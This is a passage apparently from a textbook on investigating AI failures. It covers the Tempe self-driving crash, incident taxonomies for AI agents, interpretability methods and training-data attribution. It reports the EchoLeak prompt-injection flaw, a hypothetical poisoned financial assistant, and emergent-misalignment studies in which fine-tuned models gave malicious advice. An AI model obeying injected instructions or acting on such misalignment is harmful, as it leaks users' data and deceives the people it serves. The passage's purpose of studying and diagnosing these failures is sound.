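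| Prompt: the developer's previous standing instructions | The new instructions contributed | The failure does not need the new instructions |
| Tool: a simulated payment service that always confirms | The real service's replies contributed | The failure does not need a missing confirmation |
| Surrounding code: a version that never retries a payment | The automatic retry contributed | The failure does not need the retry |
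| Model: the previous version | A difference between the models contributed | The failure does not need the new model |

The right-hand column never fully rules out a component, since another fault may be enough on its own to cause the second payment. If no single replacement helps, investigators should replace every component at once, then put the originals back one at a time. An original component that brings the failure back is enough to cause it in an otherwise sound system.

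Replacing a component can also introduce new problems. An older model may fail because the surrounding code was written for the newer model's output format, and the investigators could mistake this for the original fault. They can check for this by running the system with the replacement on tasks that it normally completes.

### The last good version and the first bad one

If the system used to work, investigators can use its history to narrow the search further. Suppose 64 changes separate the last good version from the first bad one. The investigators test the version halfway between them, keep the half in which the failure appeared, and repeat. Six tests identify the change that introduced the failure, provided there was only one such change and no later change hid the failure.

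A failure can also result from a combination of changes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. If a failure needs both change 10 and change 40, the halving search ends at change 40. Undoing that change stops the failure, but change 10 stays in the system and may combine with something else later.

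A change to the prompt is much easier to isolate. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Running the same model with the old prompt would test that explanation in minutes, with no retraining.

Retrained models are harder to compare, because training can alter every parameter at once and even a new seed produces a different network. Replacing the whole model can show that the new version is at fault, but there is no meaningful version halfway between the two. Investigators have to use the change log to list what the developers altered in the data, architecture, objective and training procedure, then retrain with one alteration at a time. Comparing versions also requires a version that worked, which some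 systems never had. The braking system's detector, for example, may never have recognised cyclists at night.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, gives a detailed timeline based on the car's data. The software used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It classified each object, predicted its path and planned the car's movements around it.

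| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
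| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

This rules out a failure to detect her at all, which was the problem in the invented braking case. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, and the system reported no sensor fault. Investigators also found no defect in the car's brakes, lights or tyres, and no evidence that fatigue, drugs or poor training had affected the operator in the driver's seat.

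The failure began after detection. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no movement history, and predicted that she would stay where she was. When one class lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software predicted that an object classified as a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. It had no built-in rule for predicting that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might cross the road. It could still have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

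The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, so that the software could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

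The delay looks like an obvious cause, but a rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that removing it would not have been enough. At 1.2 seconds the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², at which rate stopping takes

$$\frac{19.3^2}{2\times 7}\approx 27\text{ metres}.$$

With full braking from that instant, the car would have reached her at about 28 km/h. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Under that limit, the car would still have hit her at roughly 56 km/h even if it had started braking immediately. Removing the delay would have done little unless the limit changed too. Uber later removed the delay and raised the limit to 20 m/s³.

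The NTSB also considered three larger changes. The first was to leave on the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Uber had switched it off during tests because the factory system's radar could interfere with Uber's, and because the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo, the car's maker, simulated the factory system in 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17, because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

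Uber made the second comparison by replaying the crash with its software of September 2018. The newer version classified her as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away and would have braked more than four seconds before the impact. Uber had by then changed the handling of tracking history, pedestrians outside crosswalks and emergency braking, so the replay compares whole versions and does not show which change made the difference.

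The third change was an attentive operator, who would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. The actual operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier. Cameras recorded the remaining operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

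Any of these three changes would probably have prevented the death, so the crash has several causes under the but-for test. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. None of its findings concerns the training data or the structure of the software's networks. The trace ends at the component that kept changing the woman's classification, so it doesn't show whether more training images of people pushing bicycles would have helped.

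### Extending the search with CAST

CAST is the accident-investigation counterpart of STPA. Analysts identify the hazard and the safety constraint that the system violated, draw the control structure as it was at the time, and examine every controller in it, from software to government. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list what to establish for each: its unsafe control actions, the circumstances that explain them, and the flaws in its process model. Applied to the facts of the Tempe crash, this gives:

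| Controller | Unsafe control action | Process model | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Did not brake in time | The object is stationary or will stay in the next lane | Each new class erased the tracking history |
| Operator | Took over too late | The car does not need constant watching | Alone in the car, on a route driven 73 times before |
| Uber's managers | Left one operator per car with little supervision | An attentive operator will catch the software's mistakes | No safety division and no formal safety plan |
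| State of Arizona | Allowed tests without reviewing them | No information about how Uber managed distraction | No application required for tests with an operator |

The entry for the operator's process model is an inference from the NTSB's finding of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop monitoring a machine that rarely fails. A CAST analysis examines why each action seemed reasonable at the time. This matters for prevention because a replacement operator in the same car on the same empty road would probably become inattentive too.

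Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied CAST and seven other methods to the same crash before the NTSB had finished its work. The CAST analysis found failures at every level, starting with the absence of international standards, and attributed them mainly to poor control rather than poor feedback. Later evidence contradicts this in at least two places. The software discarded information about the woman's movement, and Uber's supervisors had video of their operators but rarely watched it. CAST helps investigators decide where to look for causes, but it can't make up for missing evidence.

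Three experts rated the eight methods for Stanton and preferred AcciMap, which links decisions and events across levels in one diagram and takes less time. Only AcciMap and CAST covered everything from equipment to government policy. The ratings are opinions about usefulness, and nobody scored the methods against a crash whose causes were already known.

### Incidents involving AI agents

An agent's failure can come from outside the model, for example from a web page it reads. Ezell and colleagues therefore sort possible causes into three groups. System factors are fixed before the agent is used. They are the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors, such as a vague request, an unavailable tool or a malicious instruction hidden in a document, are specific to the task. Cognitive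 errors are mistakes in how the agent handles its inputs, and they result from system and contextual factors.

There are four kinds of cognitive error. The agent that paid an invoice twice might have overlooked the confirmation (observation), read it as an error message (understanding), decided to pay again just in case (decision-making), or sent a badly formed command that paid twice (action execution). Ezell and colleagues stress that these terms describe observable behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind.

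They also set out which records help to identify which factors:

| Record | Factors it helps identify |
|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, documentation and change logs | System |
| User's request, outside text, tool versions and tool errors | Contextual |
| Model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, timestamps | All three |
| Model version, seed and other settings; access to the system | All three, mainly by allowing a rerun |

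EchoLeak was a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information shows that the scaffolding failed to block the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for the user's request or distinguished the two and obeyed anyway. Investigators would need the full input and the model's written reasoning to find out, though that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

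Companies may delete these records before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic, for example, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and longer after detected violations of its rules. They recommend longer storage for agents that do riskier work, such as making financial decisions, but acknowledge that this would reduce privacy.

The three groups are useful for generating hypotheses, but they overlap. For example, a badly chosen reward is a system factor because developers build it into training, and a contextual factor because it expresses the task. Testing a suspected factor by changing it matters more than deciding which group it belongs to.

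### What investigators can tell apart with limited access

Many investigators cannot run all these tests because another company holds the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. White-box access includes the parameters, the training data and the process that produced the model. Grey-box access covers the system around the model, including logs, prompts, stored documents and records of tool use. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside.

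They illustrate the difference with an invented incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Possible causes include poisoned training examples, a corrupted document in the assistant's database, malicious instructions in its input, a model update and a weakness in the checks on transactions.

| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
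|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | White-box | Poisoned training examples are linked to the behaviour | High |
| Financial firm | Grey-box | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour; the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Black-box | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its source could be the model or the inputs | Low |

By testing the document alone, the firm ruled it out as a sufficient cause. The document might still be necessary if the poisoned model steers clients only after reading it. The firm could check this without access to the parameters by removing the document from the full system and seeing whether the steering stops.

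The developer's "high" confidence is more debatable. It is based on training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that such methods are often approximate in large models and should count as indicators rather than proof. The confidence levels are part of an illustration, and they have not yet tested their procedure on real investigations.

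Even if a regulator can send the model unlimited questions, the developer may have updated it since the incident. If the tests find no fault, the old model may not have had one, or the update may have fixed it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose that providers supply a verifiable, time-stamped record linking each output to the model version, settings and stored documents that produced it. Insurers could add some pressure by encouraging or requiring a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends.

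### Dividing a fall in accuracy among several changes

A model can also get worse even if nobody modifies it, because the world around it changes. Suppose a carmaker has a network that distinguishes pedestrians from cyclists with 92% accuracy. The company expands into a region with darker roads. Meanwhile, its labelling team starts counting someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian instead of a cyclist. Accuracy falls to 80%, and the engineers want to know how much of the 12-point fall each change caused.

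Investigators can measure the effect of changing only the inputs by labeling images from the new region under the old rule. They can measure the effect of changing only the rule by relabeling the old region's images under the new one.

| | Old labelling rule | New labelling rule |
|---|---|---|
| Old region's images | 92 | 89 |
| New region's images | 86 | 80 |

The new images alone account for 6 points of the drop and the new rule alone accounts for 3. The remaining 3 points come from the combination. For example, people may push bicycles more often in the new region, so the new rule affects more images there.

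Shapley values give a way to divide the whole fall. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the changes are the players. The engineers work out what each change costs in every possible order and take the average. If the inputs change first, accuracy drops from 92 to 86, a cost of 6 points. If they change after the rule, it drops from 89 to 80, a cost of 9. The inputs therefore account for

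$$\frac{6+9}{2}=7.5\text{ points}.$$

The rule costs 3 points if it changes first and 6 if it changes second, which gives 4.5. The two shares add up to the full 12. For a set $N$ of $n$ changes, the share of change $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the fall in accuracy when only the changes in $S$ have happened. The number of combinations doubles with each additional change, so ten changes need 1,024 values.

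In 2021, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues connected this calculation to causal graphs in *Why Did the Distribution Change?* A causal graph splits the process that generates the data into mechanisms, each of which determines one variable from its direct causes:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_k)=\prod_{j=1}^{k}P(x_j\mid \text{direct causes of }x_j).$$

Analysts can then replace the old version of one mechanism with the new one and leave the others alone. *"Why Did the Model Fail?"* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a model's performance. It estimates performance for each mix of old and new mechanisms by reweighting existing data, so engineers don't have to collect and relabel images for each one. If dark roads make up 10% of the old images and 40% of the new ones, each dark image from the old set counts four times as much. This fails if the old set contains no dark roads, because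 there is nothing to reweight. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) combines reweighting with regression, so the estimates can remain accurate even if part of the statistical model is wrong.

All three methods assume that the analyst knows the causal graph, and a wrong graph can lead the analyst to blame a mechanism that never changed. Suppose a blurred shape appears in 80% of images with a cyclist and 20% of images without one. The share of images with a cyclist then rises from 10% to 50%, and nothing else changes. If the graph runs from cyclist to image, the only mechanism that has changed is how often cyclists appear. But the probability that an image with the blurred shape contains a cyclist has risen from 31% to 80%, so an analyst who draws the arrow from image to label would wrongly conclude that the labelling rule had changed.

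A Shapley value is also a poor estimate of how much accuracy a repair would recover. From the current accuracy of 80%, returning to the old region's images would recover 9 points and returning to the old rule would recover 6, whereas their Shapley values are 7.5 and 4.5. The gap is wider when either change alone is enough to cause the whole fall. If accuracy were 80% after the first change, the second or both, each would have a Shapley value of 6 points, but reversing only one would recover nothing.

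## Finding the mechanism inside the model

Once investigators have traced a failure to the model, they can look for the part of the network that produces it. With full access they can read every number inside, but a large model has billions of parameters and none is labelled. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, therefore relies heavily on experiments in which researchers change a few internal numbers while the model runs and measure how the output changes.

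### Activations, ablation and patching

An activation is a number that a layer computes for a particular input, unlike a parameter, which stays fixed once training ends. In the braking system's detector, each layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, and each channel responds to some pattern in the image, such as a vertical edge.

The simplest experiment is ablation, in which researchers set a group of activations to zero. If zeroing a channel makes the detector miss cyclists it normally finds, the channel matters, but it could matter for many reasons. Later layers might use it to judge the brightness of the whole image, for example. Zero also has no special meaning inside a network, so some researchers substitute the channel's average value over many inputs.

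Activation patching is more selective because the replacement values come from another run of the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it over ablation in most situations. For the braking case, engineers could take a daylight photograph of a cyclist and a darkened copy, then proceed as follows:

1. Run the detector on the daylight image and save its activations. This is the clean run.
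2. Run it on the darkened copy, in which it misses the cyclist. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run it on the darkened copy again, but replace one channel's values with those saved from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output moves back towards the clean result.
5. Repeat for the other channels.

The two images differ only in lighting, so if copying a channel restores the detection of the cyclist, that channel must carry something that darkness removed. Copying a whole layer would be less informative. In a simple chain of layers, everything later depends only on that layer, so copying it would always restore the clean result in full.

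To measure the output, the engineers can subtract the detector's score for "empty road" from its score for "cyclist". They use the raw scores, called logits, which the detector later converts into probabilities. Suppose the difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The normalised effect is

$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}=\frac{2.5-(-2.0)}{4.0-(-2.0)}=\frac{4.5}{6.0}=0.75.$$

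This one channel recovers three quarters of the gap. A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it restored the clean result, but *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that values outside this range are possible. For example, a patched score of 5.2 would give a value of 1.2. This could happen if another channel that lowers the score in daylight is inactive in the dark.

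The result also depends on the measure. If "cyclist" and "empty road" are the only options, the three logit differences correspond to probabilities of 98%, 12% and 92%, and the same patch recovers 93% of the gap in probability, compared with 75% of the gap in logit difference. In experiments on the language model GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that one word position looked much more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences most, but warn that a patch can improve the difference just by damaging the model. For example, a patch that scrambled the detector and left both scores equal would still have a measured effect of 0.33.

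The choice of inputs determines what a patching experiment can find. To locate where a language model retrieves the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome, researchers can patch activations between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If they patch from an Italian translation instead, they find where the model represents the language of the sentence. Patching a component that responds the same way to both inputs has no effect, even if the model needs that component for the task.

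### Necessary parts, sufficient parts and backups

Researchers can patch clean values into a corrupted run to test whether those values are enough to restore the behaviour, or patch corrupted values into a clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on the clean ones. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the results can differ when two components feed a third.

| Patch | The output needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
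|---|---|---|
| Clean A into the corrupted run | No effect | Restores the behaviour |
| Corrupted A into the clean run | No longer produces the behaviour | No effect |

The problem of the arsonist and the lightning also occurs in real language models. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers found that certain attention heads, components that move information between word positions, carry the right name to the end of the sentence. When they ablated one of these heads, a backup head that normally does little took over.

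Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the effect lost when a head was ablated. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.6. They think an effect of that size is usually still visible. Ablating the head and its backup together would show the full effect, but researchers first have to find the backup.

Investigators who only copy clean values into the corrupted run can also miss earlier parts of the mechanism. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Copying clean values into the corrupted run identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's output. Copying corrupted values into the clean run identifies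 both.

### Learned features and before-and-after comparisons

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activations as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

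$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of activations, and $a_i$ is the strength of that pattern for the current input. Training makes the approximation accurate while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Each pattern is a feature, also called a latent. The autoencoder that Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* has 12,288 features, of which about 40 are active for each token (a word or part of a word).

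Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. These names can be misleading because a feature may respond to unrelated kinds of text. One feature in Habibi and colleagues' study responds to requests for conspiracy stories, including Holocaust denial, and to requests to extract subject lines from company emails.

Researchers can test what a feature does by steering the model, which means replacing $h$ with $h+\alpha d_i$ as it runs. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If a model became dangerous after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, they can run the same inputs through the versions from before and after fine-tuning, then steer the features that changed most.

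### Persona features and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Broad misbehaviour caused by narrow bad training data is known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, reports the same effect from training on bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

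Nothing in the car advice concerned robbery, so Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They then ran 44 test questions through the original model and nine misaligned versions, and ranked the latents by how much higher their average activation was in the misaligned ones. When they steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, ten stood out for producing misaligned answers at strengths that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

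The most effective of these latents ranked tenth. It responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a fictional villain, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions reduced them. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), weakening it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but only partly in the one trained on bad legal advice. The latent is therefore a cause of the behaviour in both models, but probably not the only cause in the model trained on legal advice.

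The kind of misbehaviour depended on the latent. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm latent did.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate many kinds of characters during its original training. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens the malicious or sarcastic characters, because they make such answers more likely. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the misbehaviour spreads beyond the subject of the fine-tuning data.

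The latent also gave an earlier warning than the test questions did. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

Retraining the insecure-code model on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1% or less. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although bad health advice had not caused the problem. A repair can therefore work without addressing the original cause. However, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so its tendency to write insecure code had partly survived.

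This investigation was relatively easy because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had questions that reliably produced it, and compared models separated by only a short period of training. Their first account was also incomplete. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that some features had become weaker in the misaligned models. Reactivating several of them restored good behaviour, although many of the most effective ones caused only limited misalignment when researchers weakened them in the original model.

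*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, which are roles users assign to a model to get around its safeguards. It weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought the rate of such answers in misaligned models almost back to normal. The paper also traced the features to likely sources in web documents. This is the strongest recent case because the explanation holds for several models and other researchers can repeat the experiments.

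Other explanations based on features are much less complete. Habibi and colleagues studied why Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, refuses only about 63% of harmful requests. They fitted a formula that predicts refusal from 75 features. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, the formula was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing the more common outcome. Its advantage over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful requests, where it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50%. They treat the formula as a rough guide to which features matter and do not claim that it describes how the model decides.

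### Patched states that never occur naturally

A patch can create a combination of activations that no real input would produce. Suppose the detector has two activations with these properties:

- The first is 1 when the image contains a cyclist and −1 when it does not, but no later layer uses it.
- The second is 0 for every real image, but the detector would report a cyclist if it ever reached 1.

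Neither activation explains how the detector finds cyclists. Suppose researchers patch a direction that combines the two, copying their sum from one run to another and leaving their difference unchanged. An empty road gives activations of (−1, 0), with a sum of −1 and a difference of −1. A cyclist gives (1, 0), with a sum of 1. Copying that sum into the empty-road run changes its activations to (0, 1), which have a sum of 1 and a difference of −1. The detector now reports a cyclist, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that it normally uses this direction to recognise cyclists.

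Makelov and colleagues described this kind of illusion in 2024. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the debate that followed. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine internal representation can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a patch that uses such directions is not necessarily misleading. Grant and colleagues distinguished between departures from natural states that are harmless and those that activate hidden pathways. Researchers can compare patched activations with those from real inputs, but this check is imperfect because a patched state may resemble one that the model reaches naturally on a completely different input.

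### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even when an explanation passes its tests perfectly, there may be competing explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

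The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it was small enough for the researchers to test every possible subset of its parts. They found 85 subsets that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were doing. When the researchers instead started from two proposed algorithms and looked for matching neurons, both algorithms fitted, in 159 ways altogether.

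As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subsets that reproduced their output. Méloux and colleagues caution that these are toy models, and nobody can count every explanation in a large language model. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale has to show why.

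They reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. This standard is reasonable for many safety decisions. If two explanations of the detector both imply that it will miss cyclists in fog, the carmaker can restrict the system in fog without choosing between them. If they imply different behaviour in fog, the engineers can test the detector on foggy images.

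### When any mapping is allowed

In a stricter approach called causal abstraction, researchers begin with a proposed algorithm and test whether the network follows it. For example, a language model might add two-digit numbers by adding the ones, carrying a 1 if necessary, and then adding the tens. Researchers look for the internal values that represent the carry, copy them from one sum to another, and check whether the answer changes as it would in the algorithm. The carry may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train a mapping from the activations to the algorithm's variables.

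The test becomes meaningless if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm can fit any network that performs the task. Their proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that the network is large enough to represent the algorithm. In experiments on the John-and-Mary task, a flexible mapping gave a perfect match even for untrained language models with random parameters, which can't do the task. Such a match therefore cannot show how a model does the task.

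One reply is to allow only linear mappings, which can only rotate, stretch or mix the activations. In Sutter, Minder and colleagues' experiments on a model with 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's actual ability. But some models may represent information in more complicated ways that a linear mapping could miss.

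Researchers can also test the explanation on new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on different names, the match was poor. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that a good explanation should predict behaviour in circumstances researchers have not yet examined. It cites Huang and colleagues, who used internal variables found with linear mappings to help predict whether a model would succeed on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

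Linear mappings can still give false results. Sutter, Yao and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for a representation of the carry in addition, using a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. When they copied the value they found from a sum with no carry into 27 + 64, the answer could change from 91 to 81, as expected if the model adds by carrying. But when they removed the two-dimensional space that contained this value, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before.

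The mapping had connected two unrelated directions. One separated sums that need a carry from those that don't, and the other shifted the answer by ten. Ablation exposed this mistake, which patching had missed. The researchers note that other parts of the model might have compensated for the removal, so this evidence is strong but not conclusive. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that a perfect match does not by itself show where the network represents each variable.

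### Locating a fact and editing it

Patching can locate a fault in a model without showing where best to repair it. Earlier researchers had used patching to find the layers involved in recalling a fact, then edited parameters there to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the location helped. It found that patching results did not predict which layers were best to edit, and that edits in other layers could also change the fact.

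Patching shows which activations can restore the fact in a particular run, whereas editing shows which parameters can change the model's answer. The two may be in different layers, since a later layer may be able to override a fact that an earlier layer supplies. A good patching result therefore does not guarantee that an edit will work, and investigators need to test the edit itself. Localised editing has remained in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, discusses it as one of the field's safety applications.

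### How the model does it and why it learned to

A mechanism explains how a model produces a behaviour, but not why training created that mechanism. In the OpenAI study, the toxic persona latent became more active after training on insecure code and after training on bad advice about health or law. An investigator who saw only the active latent could not tell which dataset was responsible. The objective can cause similar misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers, it too became broadly misaligned.

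Similarly, if patching shows that the detector loses information about the cyclist in its third layer, the cause could still be either the downsampling or the shortage of night-time cyclists in the training data. With too few examples, the layer might never have learned to preserve the relevant pattern, even if it had enough pixels.

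## Tracing the behaviour to training data

The direct way to find out whether certain training examples caused a behaviour is to remove them, train the model again and see what changes. Nobody can do this for every example separately, since a detector trained on a million images would need a million training runs. Training-data attribution methods instead use the existing model to estimate what removing each example would do. Investigators can then retrain without the examples that have the largest estimated effect on the behaviour, to test whether they caused it.

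### Estimating the effect of removing one example

The basic estimate comes from the influence function, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted to modern machine learning. Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average penalty over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that the parameters have to minimise

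$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta).$$

The gradient, written $\nabla$, lists the slope of the penalty with respect to each parameter, and at a minimum it is zero. At $\hat\theta$ the average has a gradient of zero but the extra term usually doesn't, so the parameters must move by some amount $\Delta$. This changes the gradient of the average by about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves. At the new minimum the two gradients cancel:

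$$H\Delta+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)\approx 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

Each example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing $z$ means setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$. The estimated change in the parameters is therefore

$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\approx\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

A one-parameter model shows how accurate the estimate is. When the model is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the penalty $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, the best parameter is their mean, 4. The second derivative is 1, and the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing 10 will change the parameter by ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

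The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of all four examples, although removing one takes away a quarter of that curvature. With 1,000 examples the error would be only 0.1%. But investigators usually want to remove groups of examples, and in this model the error grows with the share of data removed. If they remove both 3 and 10, the two estimates add up to −1.25, half the true change of −2.5.

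To estimate the effect on one output, investigators multiply by the gradient for that test case:

$$\text{change in penalty on } z_{\text{test}}\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

Investigators tracing a bad output can treat it as the correct answer for the test case. A positive result then means that the training example made the bad output more likely.

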